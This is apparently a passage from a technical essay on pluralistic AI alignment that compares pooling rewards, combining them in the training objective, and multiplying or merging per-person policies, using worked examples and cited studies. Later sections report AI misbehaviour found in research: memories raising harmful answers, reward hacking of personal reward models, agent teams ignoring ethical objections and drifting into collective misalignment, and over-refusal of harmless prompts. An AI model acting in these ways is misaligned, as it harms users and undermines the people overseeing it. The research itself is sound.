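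If C's rewards were three times as large, medium would have the highest average, at 1.67. C would still rank the summaries in the same order, so the result of a majority vote would stay the same.

### Multiplying the policies

Suppose a developer trains a separate policy for each reader, with the same reference model π₀ and the same KL penalty strength β. The exact solution for reader k is

π_k(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β) / Z_k.

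Now raise each policy to the power of that reader's weight w_k and multiply the results:

π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · π₃(y)^w₃ = π₀(y)^(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + w₃r₃(y))/β) / constant.

If the weights sum to one, the reference model appears exactly once. The constant is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves the policy that training on the weighted average reward would have produced.

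In the example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives the three lengths equal probability. A's policy then gives short, medium and long summaries probabilities of 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%. B's policy gives the same probabilities in reverse order, and C's gives 21%, 58% and 21%. Multiplying the three policies with equal weights and rescaling gives 37%, 26% and 37%. Training one policy on the average rewards gives the same probabilities.

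The results no longer match when the penalties are unequal. If C's policy had a β of 1/3 while the others had a β of 1, C's rewards would count three times as much in the product. Medium would rise to 41% and become the most likely length, even though the stated weights stayed the same. Each reader's effective weight is w_k divided by the β used for that reader.

Weights that don't sum to one cause a different error. With a weight of 1 for each reader, the product contains three copies of the reference model. If the reference model makes one response twice as likely as another, the product starts from a ratio of eight to one. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives the general correction, which is to multiply the product by the reference model raised to the power of one minus the sum of the weights. The corrected product matches the model trained on the weighted sum of the rewards.

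The equality also offers a way round one limit of pooled data. A developer can't recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but one who knows which reader made each comparison can run DPO separately for each reader and multiply the results. With enough data and readers who choose as Bradley–Terry assumes, the product follows the average reward and favours short and long summaries. The developer could just as well use the same reader labels to fit three rewards and average them before training.

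### Mixing the policies

A plain mixture averages the policies' probabilities, as Modular Pluralism does for distributional answers. This is equivalent to picking a reader at random and answering with that reader's policy. In the example it gives 39%, 22% and 39%, close to the product's 37%, 26% and 37%. The resemblance disappears when the KL penalty is weaker:

| Method | Short, medium, long at β = 1 | Short, medium, long at β = 0.1 |
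|---|---|---|
| Pooled anonymous comparisons | 33%, 34%, 33% | 32%, 36%, 32% |
| Training on the average reward, or the product of policies | 37%, 26%, 37% | 49%, 2%, 49% |
| Plain mixture of policies | 39%, 22%, 39% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

At β = 0.1, each reader's policy almost always gives that reader's favourite. The mixture therefore gives each favourite a third of the time, including C's. The product almost never gives medium, because medium has a lower average reward and a weak penalty magnifies the difference.

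A mixture preserves the share of people who want each answer, which suits a developer who wants the model's answers to match the population's. Multiplying instead favors the answers with the highest average reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) describes the standard RLHF solution as a weighted geometric average that includes the reference model, so multiplying extends what ordinary training already does.

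Both operations depend on how the developer divides people up. Wu and Bodhwani point out that, with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one's opinion changes. If the developer trained two identical models for C and weighted all four models equally, the average reward would be 1 for every length, so the product would not favour any length. Averaging the four rewards before training would give the same result, so moving the combining step does not protect against a poor choice of groups.

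Averaging the models' parameters is a third operation. It takes less compute because only the merged model runs, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with multiplying the policies. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that parameter averaging cannot always produce the best policy for a weighted reward. When they weighted three goals equally for a helpful assistant, multiplying the policies gave 12.8% more reward overall than averaging the parameters.

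### One word at a time

The derivation multiplies the probabilities of whole responses. A language model has far too many possible responses to list and rescale, so Shi and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the next token, a word or part of a word, and choose the token with the highest product. Hamidieh and colleagues' version rescales the products at each step and can draw a token at random. If it does so, a response has the probability

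π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ · π₃(y)^w₃ / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T),

where T is the number of tokens and each Z is the rescaling factor for one step. These factors depend on the text written so far, so different responses get divided by different numbers. The exact product divides every response by the same number.

Suppose the first word of a summary determines whether it will be short, and a later word determines whether it will be medium or long. A wants a long summary and C wants a medium one, so both strongly favor a first word that rules out short. The decoder uses only their preferences about the first word at that step, so their later disagreement has no effect on it. The final probabilities are 29% for short, 30% for medium and 41% for long, although short and long have the same average reward and should have tied. If the first word had instead separated long summaries from the rest, short would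 have come out ahead.

Hamidieh and colleagues measured this gap on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with policies trained on simple properties of text such as readability and formality. They drew responses of up to 96 tokens from the token-by-token decoder, then reweighted them to approximate the exact product. The two distributions moved further apart as they combined more rewards. But the combined reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations, and in all six settings the token-by-token decoder was closer than the exact product to a policy trained on the combined reward.

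*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) tested a similar correction when multiplying together the answer probabilities that one model produced from several lines of reasoning. The correction mostly changed the wording and had little effect on task performance.

These results suggest that the shortcut is often good enough, but neither experiment involved people in conflict. Readability and formality build up gradually over a response, whereas an early sentence can commit the model to one side of a dispute. That case is closer to the summary example, and the error could be larger.

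### Training that discards the strength of preferences

The equality also requires each policy to be the exact solution for its reward. Shi and colleagues prove that if every policy's log-probability for every response is within L of the exact value, the product falls short of the best achievable value of the training objective by at most 2 · e^C · L, where C limits how far the policies are from the reference model. Keeping L small is demanding, because a tenfold error in the probability of a single rare response makes L at least 2.3.

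Some common algorithms introduce a more systematic error. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, scores several responses to a prompt and usually divides their rewards by the standard deviation within that group. Hamidieh and colleagues note that this discards the scale of the reward. Their DPO training also discarded it, because it used only which of two responses scored higher. Each policy then moves about equally far from the reference model, however strong or weak the original rewards were.

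For a divided population, this can reverse the result. If GRPO samples the three lengths equally often, the standard deviation is 1.70 for A's and B's rewards and 0.47 for C's. After division, A's and B's 4 points for their favourites become 2.35, while C's single point for medium becomes 2.12. The average is now 0.78 for short and long and 1.10 for medium. Separately trained policies would therefore favour medium when multiplied together. A single policy trained on the original average would still favour short and long, because dividing one pooled reward by one number doesn't change its order. (The standard deviation also shifts during real training, so this calculation describes only the initial pull.)

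A developer may want to put everyone's scores on the same scale, for instance to guard against people who report extreme scores. But then the developer should choose this openly, and could apply the same scaling before averaging. Otherwise, a change that seems to affect only where preferences are combined also changes the aggregation rule.

### Protecting the worst-off

If C is left out for now, a developer who wants to protect whichever of A and B does worse can score each response by the lower of the two readers' rewards and train on that score. This matches the end of Park and colleagues' family of formulas that counts only the worst-off person. Short and long responses score 0, and medium responses score 1. With a negligible KL penalty, the policy always gives the medium response, which is worth 1 to each reader.

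MaxMin-RLHF compares the readers' average rewards over everything the policy does. Its policy can choose between short and long answers at random with equal probability, which gives each reader an average reward of 2. Both methods use the same rewards and protect the worst-off reader, but this random choice gives each reader twice the reward that the other method does.

Research on decisions with several objectives has long separated these two calculations. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares two policies under a rule that multiplies two objectives together. One policy earns 50% more of each objective on average, but its product is zero on every run. It is the better policy if the rule applies to the averages, but the worse one if the rule applies to each run. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states that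 applying the rule before or after averaging makes no difference for a weighted sum, but can lead to very different policies under other rules.

Neither order is always right. Someone who asks for summaries every day may be happy to get their favourite half the time, but someone who needs a single summary of a medical report has only one chance of getting theirs, and may be better off with the guaranteed medium summary.

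Developers can move some worst-off objectives to answer time. *MPO* proves that the policy that maximises the lowest normalised reward, with a KL penalty, is a weighted product of the separately trained policies. With A and B, the weights are one half each, and at β = 1 the product gives 42%, 16% and 42%, a softened version of the coin flip. The developer must first find the weights by solving an optimisation problem over many prompts, and must solve it again after adding a person or objective.

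The weights also depend on where each reader's zero point lies. With C back in the example and the rewards left as they are, C is the worst-off and gets all the weight, so the policy answers medium 58% of the time. *MPO* normalises the rewards by subtracting

β · log(average of exp(r/β) under the reference model).

This lowers A's and B's rewards by about 3 points each and C's by less than half a point. A and B now look worst-off, C's weight falls to zero, and the policy answers medium 16% of the time. The normalisation lets a developer calculate the weights from the policies alone, but the policies no longer contain the rewards' original zero points. A developer who cared about the zero points would have to keep the rewards as well.

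The worst-off rule can also operate while the model is writing. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) generate several candidate blocks of text and predict how well each would serve every objective if the reference model finished the response. Their algorithm gives more weight to the objectives doing worst, chooses a block, and recalculates the weights for the next one. A fixed product of policies can't reproduce this because the weights change within a single answer. The method aims for a compromise at every step, whereas MaxMin-RLHF can accept a poor result for someone on one question if that person does well on others.

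### Voting on answers or on policies

The result of a vote can change when the options on the ballot change. In a vote on single answers, medium beats short and long by two readers to one. If the same three readers instead vote between the policies "always medium" and "flip a coin between short and long", the coin flip wins two to one. A and B vote for it because they expect 2 from the coin flip and 1 from medium, while C votes for medium.

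The same readers, using the same majority rule, have rejected the answer they chose before. Their choices are consistent because A and B would each accept a 50% chance of a summary they dislike in exchange for a 50% chance of one they like very much, and a vote on single answers doesn't let them express this. Multiplying anyone's rewards by ten wouldn't change either result, so where the vote takes place affects the outcome even under rules that ignore the scale of people's rewards.

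Nash learning also trains a whole policy, but it uses the shares of people who prefer one response to another. Medium wins 50.3% of comparisons against each rival, so it also wins 50.3% against the coin flip. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would always answer medium. The outcome of putting a vote into the training objective therefore also depends on what the developer decides people should compare.

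A developer can move the combining step without changing the result when the rule is a weighted average of rewards, but generally not when it is a minimum or a majority. A weighted average gives the same total whether the developer averages over people first or over responses first, and the exponential in the RLHF solution turns that sum into a product of policies. The results match provided that the weights, reference model and β are the same, the product covers whole responses, and training is exact. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses the product formula for linear rules. For other rules it needs a different method, which moves the policy's expected rewards towards a target set. Results under a minimum or a majority can still match in particular cases, such as when everybody has the same favourite answer.

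### What experiments have compared

No published experiment appears to have taken one dataset of conflicting preferences from different people and changed only the stage at which they are combined. The closest tests combine objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than different people's preferences, and they do so by averaging, where theory predicts that the stage makes no difference.

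Shi and colleagues compared multiplied policies with models retrained on weighted sums of the same rewards. For Reddit summaries, where the two rewards measured quality and faithfulness, multiplying generally did better than retraining. For a helpful assistant, retraining balanced harmlessness and humour better. The two methods would give equal results if training were exact and the policies were multiplied over whole responses instead of token by token, so these differences come from those two approximations.

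Hamidieh and colleagues measured more directly how close the product comes to the trained policy. On mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers and short responses, the product's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's and its average length within 15 tokens. With policies trained on learned reward models, the product recovered 78% to 108% of the trained policy's gain in reward, and it was closer to the trained policy than the reference model was for all 11 combinations. On nine combinations of simple text properties, after the researchers strengthened the product to make up for GRPO's lost scale, its median error in reward was the same as that of a repeat training run with a different random seed.

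In their DPO results, the product reached a similar reward to the trained policy, but it was closer to that policy than the reference model was for only 13 of 32 combinations. Two policies can earn the same average reward while giving quite different answers, so the average alone is not enough to compare them. If each reward represented a person's preferences, the two policies might disadvantage different people.

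Other comparisons change more than the combining step. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that adding rewards together makes conflicting goals compete within each training update, so the policy does worse on all of them. They instead train one branch of a model for each reward and combine the branches as the model generates its answer. On science questions, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.7 with this method, against 45.0 with the best method that combined rewards first. With a different model of three billion parameters, the scores were 69.3 and 68.7. But the method also trains an extra branch to recognise failures on any of the goals and uses the combined policy to generate its training responses, so the gains may come from those changes.

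*MPO* also reports better results than MaxMin-RLHF with Qwen 2.5-7B. Its lowest win rate across helpfulness, harmlessness and humour was 53.1%, against 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF, at β = 0.5, and 46.3% against 44.6% at β = 0.1. However, *MPO* trained its policies on preference data, while the MaxMin-RLHF baseline used three ready-made reward models with a different normalisation, so the two methods did not use the same preferences. Srewa and colleagues do use answers from real populations, but they vary the combining rule and keep the placement fixed.

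A clean test would fit a reward for each person from preference comparisons labelled by person. Researchers could then compare a policy trained on the average of those rewards with the product of policies trained on each person's reward, using the same β and no rescaling. In a second test, they could compare applying a worst-off rule to single responses with applying it to whole policies. They could report the results for each person as well as the average. Based on the summary example, the difference should be small in the first test and large in the second.

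## Which placement leaves alignment techniques usable for any target

If alignment techniques worked equally well for anyone's values, researchers could develop the techniques first and choose the values later. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, calls the idea that they can do this the "simple thesis" and doubts it. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as possible over time, which suits moral theories that also involve maximising something, such as act utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much happiness it produces. Theories that require only that people have enough of certain goods fit less well, and rights are harder still to fit because they are difficult to add up.

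Suppose an assistant could answer a popular question by revealing one person's medical history. If a thousand readers each gain 1 unit of reward and the patient loses 500, revealing it increases the total reward. Even if the patient's loss is raised to 2,000, revealing it still increases the total once there are more than 2,000 readers. Someone who believes in a right to privacy would say the number of readers is irrelevant. A developer can impose the right as a constraint instead, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods for doing so require a complete specification of the constraint in advance, and the trained system respects it only approximately. He still thinks the simple thesis may describe a good design goal, as long as developers deliberately build for a wide range of values.

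Juggins (2025), in *How to specify an alignment target*, is also dissatisfied with separating how to align a system from what to align it to, partly because some targets are easier to implement than others. Developers have to turn a high-level idea into a detailed specification, and then into something a training process can use. Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant skipped the detailed specification. Crowd workers rated responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, so in practice their ratings defined those terms. A different target would have needed new instructions, new ratings and perhaps new raters, even with the same training code.

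The number of people giving instructions matters too. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish "single/single delegation", in which one stakeholder directs one AI system, from "multi/single delegation", in which several do. They count an institution as one stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for the system to treat it like one person, but leave open when a real institution meets that condition. A pooled reward gives the optimiser one objective, as a single stakeholder would, however divided the people behind it are.

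Critch and Krueger also doubt that a powerful system built for one stakeholder would keep serving only that stakeholder. Outsiders would want some control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system once they saw what it could do. So a technique that works only for one person could soon have to serve a group.

### What changes when one person becomes a group

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers originally designed RLHF for one person's feedback, but developers almost always train on judgements from many people. This suggests that we can test whether a technique is usable for any target by taking a pipeline that works for one person, replacing that person with a group, and listing what the developer has to change.

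| Component | One reward before training | Combining in the objective | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Choose whose judgements to collect, and record who made each one | The same, though Nash learning needs only the share preferring each response | Collect enough data from every community or person |
| Reward model | Fit personal rewards and add a rule for combining them | Fit one reward per group, or a model of pairwise preferences | No change for each community or person |
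| Optimiser | No change | New objective, often a new algorithm | No change for each model, but add a combiner |
| Evaluation | Check results for each group | Check results for each group | Check each model, then the combined answers |
| Human oversight | Agree who may correct the policy | Agree who may correct the policy | Agree who may correct each model and the combiner |

A component may pass this test only partly. Its code may run without edits even though a proof about its behaviour no longer applies. Evaluation results for a model can also lose their value if people will only use that model combined with others.

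The placements differ most in the reward model and the optimiser, and evaluation changes under all of them. A developer aligning a model to one person can ask that person whether the answers are good, but developers aligning to many people tend to rely on automatic judges, which are weak at judging answers for individuals. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict human ratings of personalised answers, and the correlation reached only about 0.3. The strongest language models acting as judges did no better. Trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so the paper recommends that the user ideally be the judge.

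*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested general-purpose reward models on individual users' preferences. A seven-billion-parameter model was right 66% to 75% of the time, depending on the topic, and larger models were not reliably more accurate. A good score on a general benchmark is therefore limited evidence that a reward model will judge responses according to a particular person's preferences.

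Critch and Krueger distinguish three human abilities involved in oversight: understanding what a system will do, instructing it, and regaining control when instructions fail. A single owner who thinks the system is malfunctioning can switch it off, but members of a group may disagree about whether it is, so they also need a rule for deciding whether to switch it off. Critch and Krueger list shared control over a system's execution as a separate research problem. Using separate models makes understanding harder, because explaining one answer requires examining several models and a combiner.

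### One reward and one consistent judge

The case for leaving existing techniques unchanged is strongest with pooling, because the optimiser still receives a single reward. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, lends this some support. The theorem assumes that people share the same beliefs about the world, that they and the AI system all follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Under these assumptions, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Such a pooled reward is as consistent as one person's, so an optimiser can treat the group as one person.

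The difficulty comes earlier, because standard reward fitting wrongly treats a mixed population as one consistent judge. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that one part of a group's values can survive this mistake. In their model, each person's reward for an action has a personal part and a shared part, which subtracts a penalty K if the action is unsafe. People compare sequences of L actions. If M is the largest personal reward or loss from any one action, personal tastes can separate two sequences by at most 2LM. So if

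K > 2LM,

everyone prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, a single reward fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks them the same way.

On other matters, the fitted reward can end up following whoever supplied most of the data. A second theorem gives a share of the data above which the fitted ranking matches one type of person's ranking exactly:

(T − 1) / (T + m).

T is the number of possible sequences, and m is the smallest number of sequences that this type of person ranks between any pair that people disagree about. With T = 10, the threshold is 60% if m = 5 and 90% if m = 0, which happens when people disagree about two sequences that this type ranks next to each other.

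Lin and Brown checked both results on simulated robots, with one group supplying ten times as much data as the rest. The fitted reward scored safe movement above unsafe, as the first theorem predicts, but overrated the speed or direction that the majority preferred. They then learned a range of behaviours from the crowd's comparisons and trained a second policy to choose among them for each new task. This kept the shared safety rules and worked better on unbalanced data.

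The first theorem applies only to rules that everybody accepts and cares about more than anything else at stake, so it doesn't cover disagreements about what counts as unsafe, such as in advice about drugs or abortion.

### New objectives need new proofs

Combining preferences in the training objective requires a different optimiser, though the code change can be small, as in MaxMin-RLHF. The theory is harder to reuse. DPO, for example, relies on the exact solution for a single reward that is fixed before training. The best policy for the worst-off objective also follows from a single reward, a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, but only groups tied for worst-off under the finished policy have a positive weight, so nobody knows the weights before training. DPO needs comparisons that reflect the weighted sum from the start, and pooling all the groups' comparisons doesn't provide them.

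Nash learning also needed its own convergence proof, which doesn't extend to neural networks. Proofs about RLHF for one reward often assume that training explores a wide enough range of responses. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that the corresponding condition for learning many people's individual rewards at once is diversity among the users, and argues that it is both necessary and sufficient. If no existing users care about brevity, for instance, their comparisons may contain little information that would help a later user who does.

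This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a proof that an algorithm converges for any set of group rewards also covers new populations. MaxMin-RLHF accepts any groups' rewards, so it can serve different groups' values without modification. But it works for only one aggregation rule, whereas an optimiser for a single reward works with any rule that produces a score for each response.

To notice when training is going wrong, the developer also has to monitor a reward for each group instead of a single reward, since the worst-off group's average can rise while every other group's falls.

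### Training a model for each person

Training a separate model for each person appears to reuse existing alignment methods most directly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of personalising reward models on three datasets. In one dataset, a simulated user agreed with the majority only a third of the time. A reward model shared by all users failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate one succeeded. However, a method that is safe with feedback from a broad group of annotators may not be safe with feedback from one person.

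The researchers then took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and tuned it further on each person's preferences. Tuning on the two datasets with simulated users, who often disagreed, lowered its scores on a standard safety and reasoning benchmark by up to 20%. Tuning on Reddit summaries, where annotators mostly agreed, barely changed the scores. The damage therefore appeared where people disagreed more, which is also where personalisation could help most. The benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, so the drop is only indirect evidence about how a policy trained on that reward would behave.

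Personal reward models may also be easier to exploit. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that they learn from limited and often narrow feedback, so a policy is more likely to find responses that score well but aren't what the person wants. The paper suggests adding a safety model shared by all users.

Personalising through the prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it can still weaken safety training. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five language models memories of ordinary conversations with ten fictional users. They tried five memory systems with each model and sent the same harmful requests with and without the memories. Harmful answers became more common in all 25 combinations. The smallest increase was with GPT-4o-mini, from 23.1% to 26.8% of requests, and the largest was with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 9.0% to 30.9%. In a further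 test with GPT-4o, the rate rose mainly when the memories and the request were about similar subjects. Guo and colleagues conclude that models treat the personal context as a sign that the request is innocent.

Information about a person can also make answers safer. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for individual students, every model selected for the comparison did better when it had the student's profile. These findings are compatible because a profile can help a model identify a risk specific to one student, while memories can make it less likely to refuse a request that it should refuse from anyone. A developer who stores each person's examples in the prompt, the cheapest way to keep people separate, should therefore repeat the safety tests with those examples included.

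### Combining models that were safe separately

Even if every community's model is acceptably safe, the combined system may not be. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 5% of the time. The first gives safe answer A 94% of the time and safe answer B 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. A mixture of the two gives the harmful answer 5% of the time. Multiplying the policies with equal weights gives it about 20% of the time, because each model assigns very low probability to the other's usual safe answer.

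Training one policy on the average of the two rewards would give the same 20%, so the problem comes from the aggregation rule rather than the placement. But the placement affects whether the developer notices, because testing the single policy would reveal the 20%, while testing the two models separately will show 5% both times.

A selector that chooses among several models' answers can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. If six models answer independently and each gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, at least one answer is harmful 26% of the time. A selector that always chose a harmful answer when there was one would raise the rate to 26%, while one that reliably avoided them would bring it close to zero.

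The effects of averaging the models' parameters are harder to predict. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to classify medical prompts into four levels of harm and another to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two copies by four standard methods.

| Model | Correct level of harm | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
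|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to classify | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merged models | 0.6% to 12.9% | 81.1% to 85.3% | 72.9% to 81.0% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but classified prompts worse than random guessing would. The two kinds of training had changed the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal model had learned from about 29 times as many examples, and its parameter changes were four to five times larger. When Choudhary and colleagues trained both models on the same amount of data, models merged with three of the methods still classified no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The model merged with the fourth reached 20.0%, but its refusals fell to 29.2%.

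This result comes from one small model and one pair of skills, but it suggests a risk in merging community models. A community with more training text could dominate the merged model even if every community has the same stated weight.

The effect of merging on safety also depends on the starting models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 120 merged models and found that adding a harmless mathematics skill left ordinary refusals intact in two well-aligned models but eroded them in a weakly aligned one. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged aligned models with their versions from before alignment training. The merged models' scores for avoiding toxic text fell to around the level of the unaligned versions, but their scores on hazardous knowledge hardly changed. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls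 for safety tests on the merged model itself.

Safety training can also carry over too strongly. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes a safety-tuned model's next-token scores into another model's while searching over several possible continuations. The combination refused 78% to 94% of harmful requests, but with Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on one set of harmless prompts rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. The search itself contributed to the refusals of harmful requests. They still rose by roughly 25 to 52 percentage points when an unaligned model of the same size replaced the safety-tuned one, and safety tuning added about 25 more.

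The most detailed evidence on whole systems comes from agents that divide up a job. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents with a single agent running the same model on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethical ones. For the consulting tasks, a language model graded proposals from 1 to 7 against principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, or 2.27 points higher excluding refusals. Human raters, who judged 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams, also rated the single agents' work as more ethical (0.72 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1).

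Dividing the work was part of the cause, because agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. When some agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped including them. A summariser that leaves out a community's comment could do similar damage.

Better training of the individual model helped on some tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethical shortfall on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a task about treating sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 on a task about recommending news. With two GPT models, Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap. They conclude that alignment "does not compose by default", which is fair given how much the results vary by model and task.

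*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also finds that agents that give aligned answers when questioned alone can settle on the opposite position as a group. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports large changes in outcomes when the same agents speak in a different order. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which reviews this research, acknowledges that no study established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The results show that a group of agents can be misaligned even if each agent passes tests individually, but they don't show whether perfectly aligned agents would also fail as a group.

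*Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that unreliable agents can form a reliable system if developers control what information each one sees, so that they check each other's work. Its evidence includes the writing of the paper itself, but a human author also checked the output and corrected errors, so the agents' structure can't fully explain the result.

None of these teams contained models of different communities, so the numbers don't apply directly to a system like Modular Pluralism. But that system's larger model also adds material of its own, which testing the community models would not cover. Being able to add and remove models also increases the amount of testing needed, because six community models can form 63 combinations and a safety result for one may not hold for another.

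### If preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim even for one person, an objection that applies to every placement. Preferences change over time and depend on context, and some choices have no settled answer. Any single reward implies a complete ranking of the options, which a person may not have. For example, someone may be unable to say which of two careers is better. If a reward model scores the two careers equally, a slightly higher salary in the first should make it the better choice, yet the person may remain just as undecided.

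They accept using rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people know how to trade cost against comfort. For a general assistant, they propose aligning it to standards for its role, which the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others. Assistants with different roles could follow different standards.

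If preferences are a poor target even for one person, combining them at a different stage won't fix that. But many existing alignment techniques could still be used with a different target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that RLHF annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, rather than whether they personally want it, so existing methods already teach something closer to standards for a role. People disagree about standards too, so somebody still has to combine their judgements when, for example, one annotator finds a joke demeaning and another sees nothing wrong with it.

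The objection does affect which rule to use. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but if the question is what the model ought to do, there is a case for giving copyright holders a veto. For judgements of harm, a developer might rely on the people most exposed to it. Data collection is therefore the part of the pipeline that depends most on the target, because the target affects both what to ask and whom to ask.

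### How far each placement is target-agnostic

Pooling preferences into one reward lets developers use the same optimiser for any values they can express as one score per response. This is the closest any placement comes to making alignment techniques usable for any target, but rights and goals for the policy's overall mix of responses are hard to express this way. The guarantees also cover only how well training optimises the pooled reward, not whether that reward represents the group.

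Methods that combine preferences in the training objective can be used with anyone's values, but each is designed for a specific aggregation rule. A developer who wants a different rule may need a new algorithm and proof.

When each community or person has a separate model, a developer can use the same training method for all of them. But the safety results depend on the target, because personal data can weaken earlier safety training and the component that combines the models can change how the finished system behaves. The developer therefore has to test the whole system again each time a community joins.

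## Where each placement puts the value choices, and who can see them

Every placement involves value choices, meaning decisions that affect whose preferences the finished model follows and how closely. Some look like routine engineering. A value choice is hidden if nobody wrote it down as a choice, if outsiders can't inspect it, or if nobody can change it without retraining a model.

A choice can be hidden in one of these ways and open in another. If a company publishes the code for a worst-off objective, anyone can read the rule, but changing it still takes another training run. The KL penalty's strength, β, is visible in a settings file but looks purely technical. When a developer multiplies people's policies, though, unequal values of β give those people unequal influence.

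A 2024 post in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, lists questions that people can mistake for background assumptions in RLHF: who labels which responses, whether they give scores or rankings, whether several people label the same response, and whether every prompt is labeled by the same number of people. The next table extends the list to all three placements.

| Placement | Value choice | Where it usually appears | What changing it takes |
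|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Who rates | Recruitment rules and quality checks | New ratings, then retraining |
| | Which responses they compare | Sampling settings | New ratings, then retraining |
| | Rating scale | Questionnaire | New ratings, then retraining |
| | Treatment of ties and disagreement | Data-preparation code | Retraining |
| | Scaling of rewards | Training code | Retraining |
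| In the objective | Welfare rule | Training code | Retraining |
| | Group boundaries | Data labels, or a chosen number of groups | New group rewards, then retraining |
| | β | Settings file | Retraining |
| When answering | Which communities have a model | List of models | Training one more model |
| | Texts each model learns from | Dataset description | Retraining that model |
| | Weights | Settings file | Editing a few numbers |
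| | Summarising prompt | Prompt file | Editing a sentence |
| | Candidate answers | Sampling settings | Generating more answers |

Combining preferences later adds choices without removing the earlier ones. MaxMin-RLHF still needs raters, pairs of responses and a way to record judgements, and it adds the choice of group boundaries. A jury of personal reward models needs comparisons from every juror. The advantage of combining late is that some of the added choices are easy to change.

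The choice of which responses to compare is easy to overlook, but in pooled training it can change which response wins even if nobody's preferences change. Wu and Bodhwani add that raters can't select a view that nobody shows them, so a dataset can draw on diverse people and still contain a narrow set of opinions. Simulated jurors can't select views they aren't shown either.

### Varying the choices made before training

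Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), measured how much several of these choices matter. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five responses to prompts about gender. They rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time.

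The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, changing one choice at a time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the new responses from 0 to 1. The next table shows how far each option lowered the score, compared with the same models before fine-tuning.

| Choice | Option | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of disagreement | Keep every rating | −0.242 |
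| | Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | Pick one rating at random | −0.146 |
| | Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |

Keeping every rating cut toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale cut it about 22% more than the two-point scale. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

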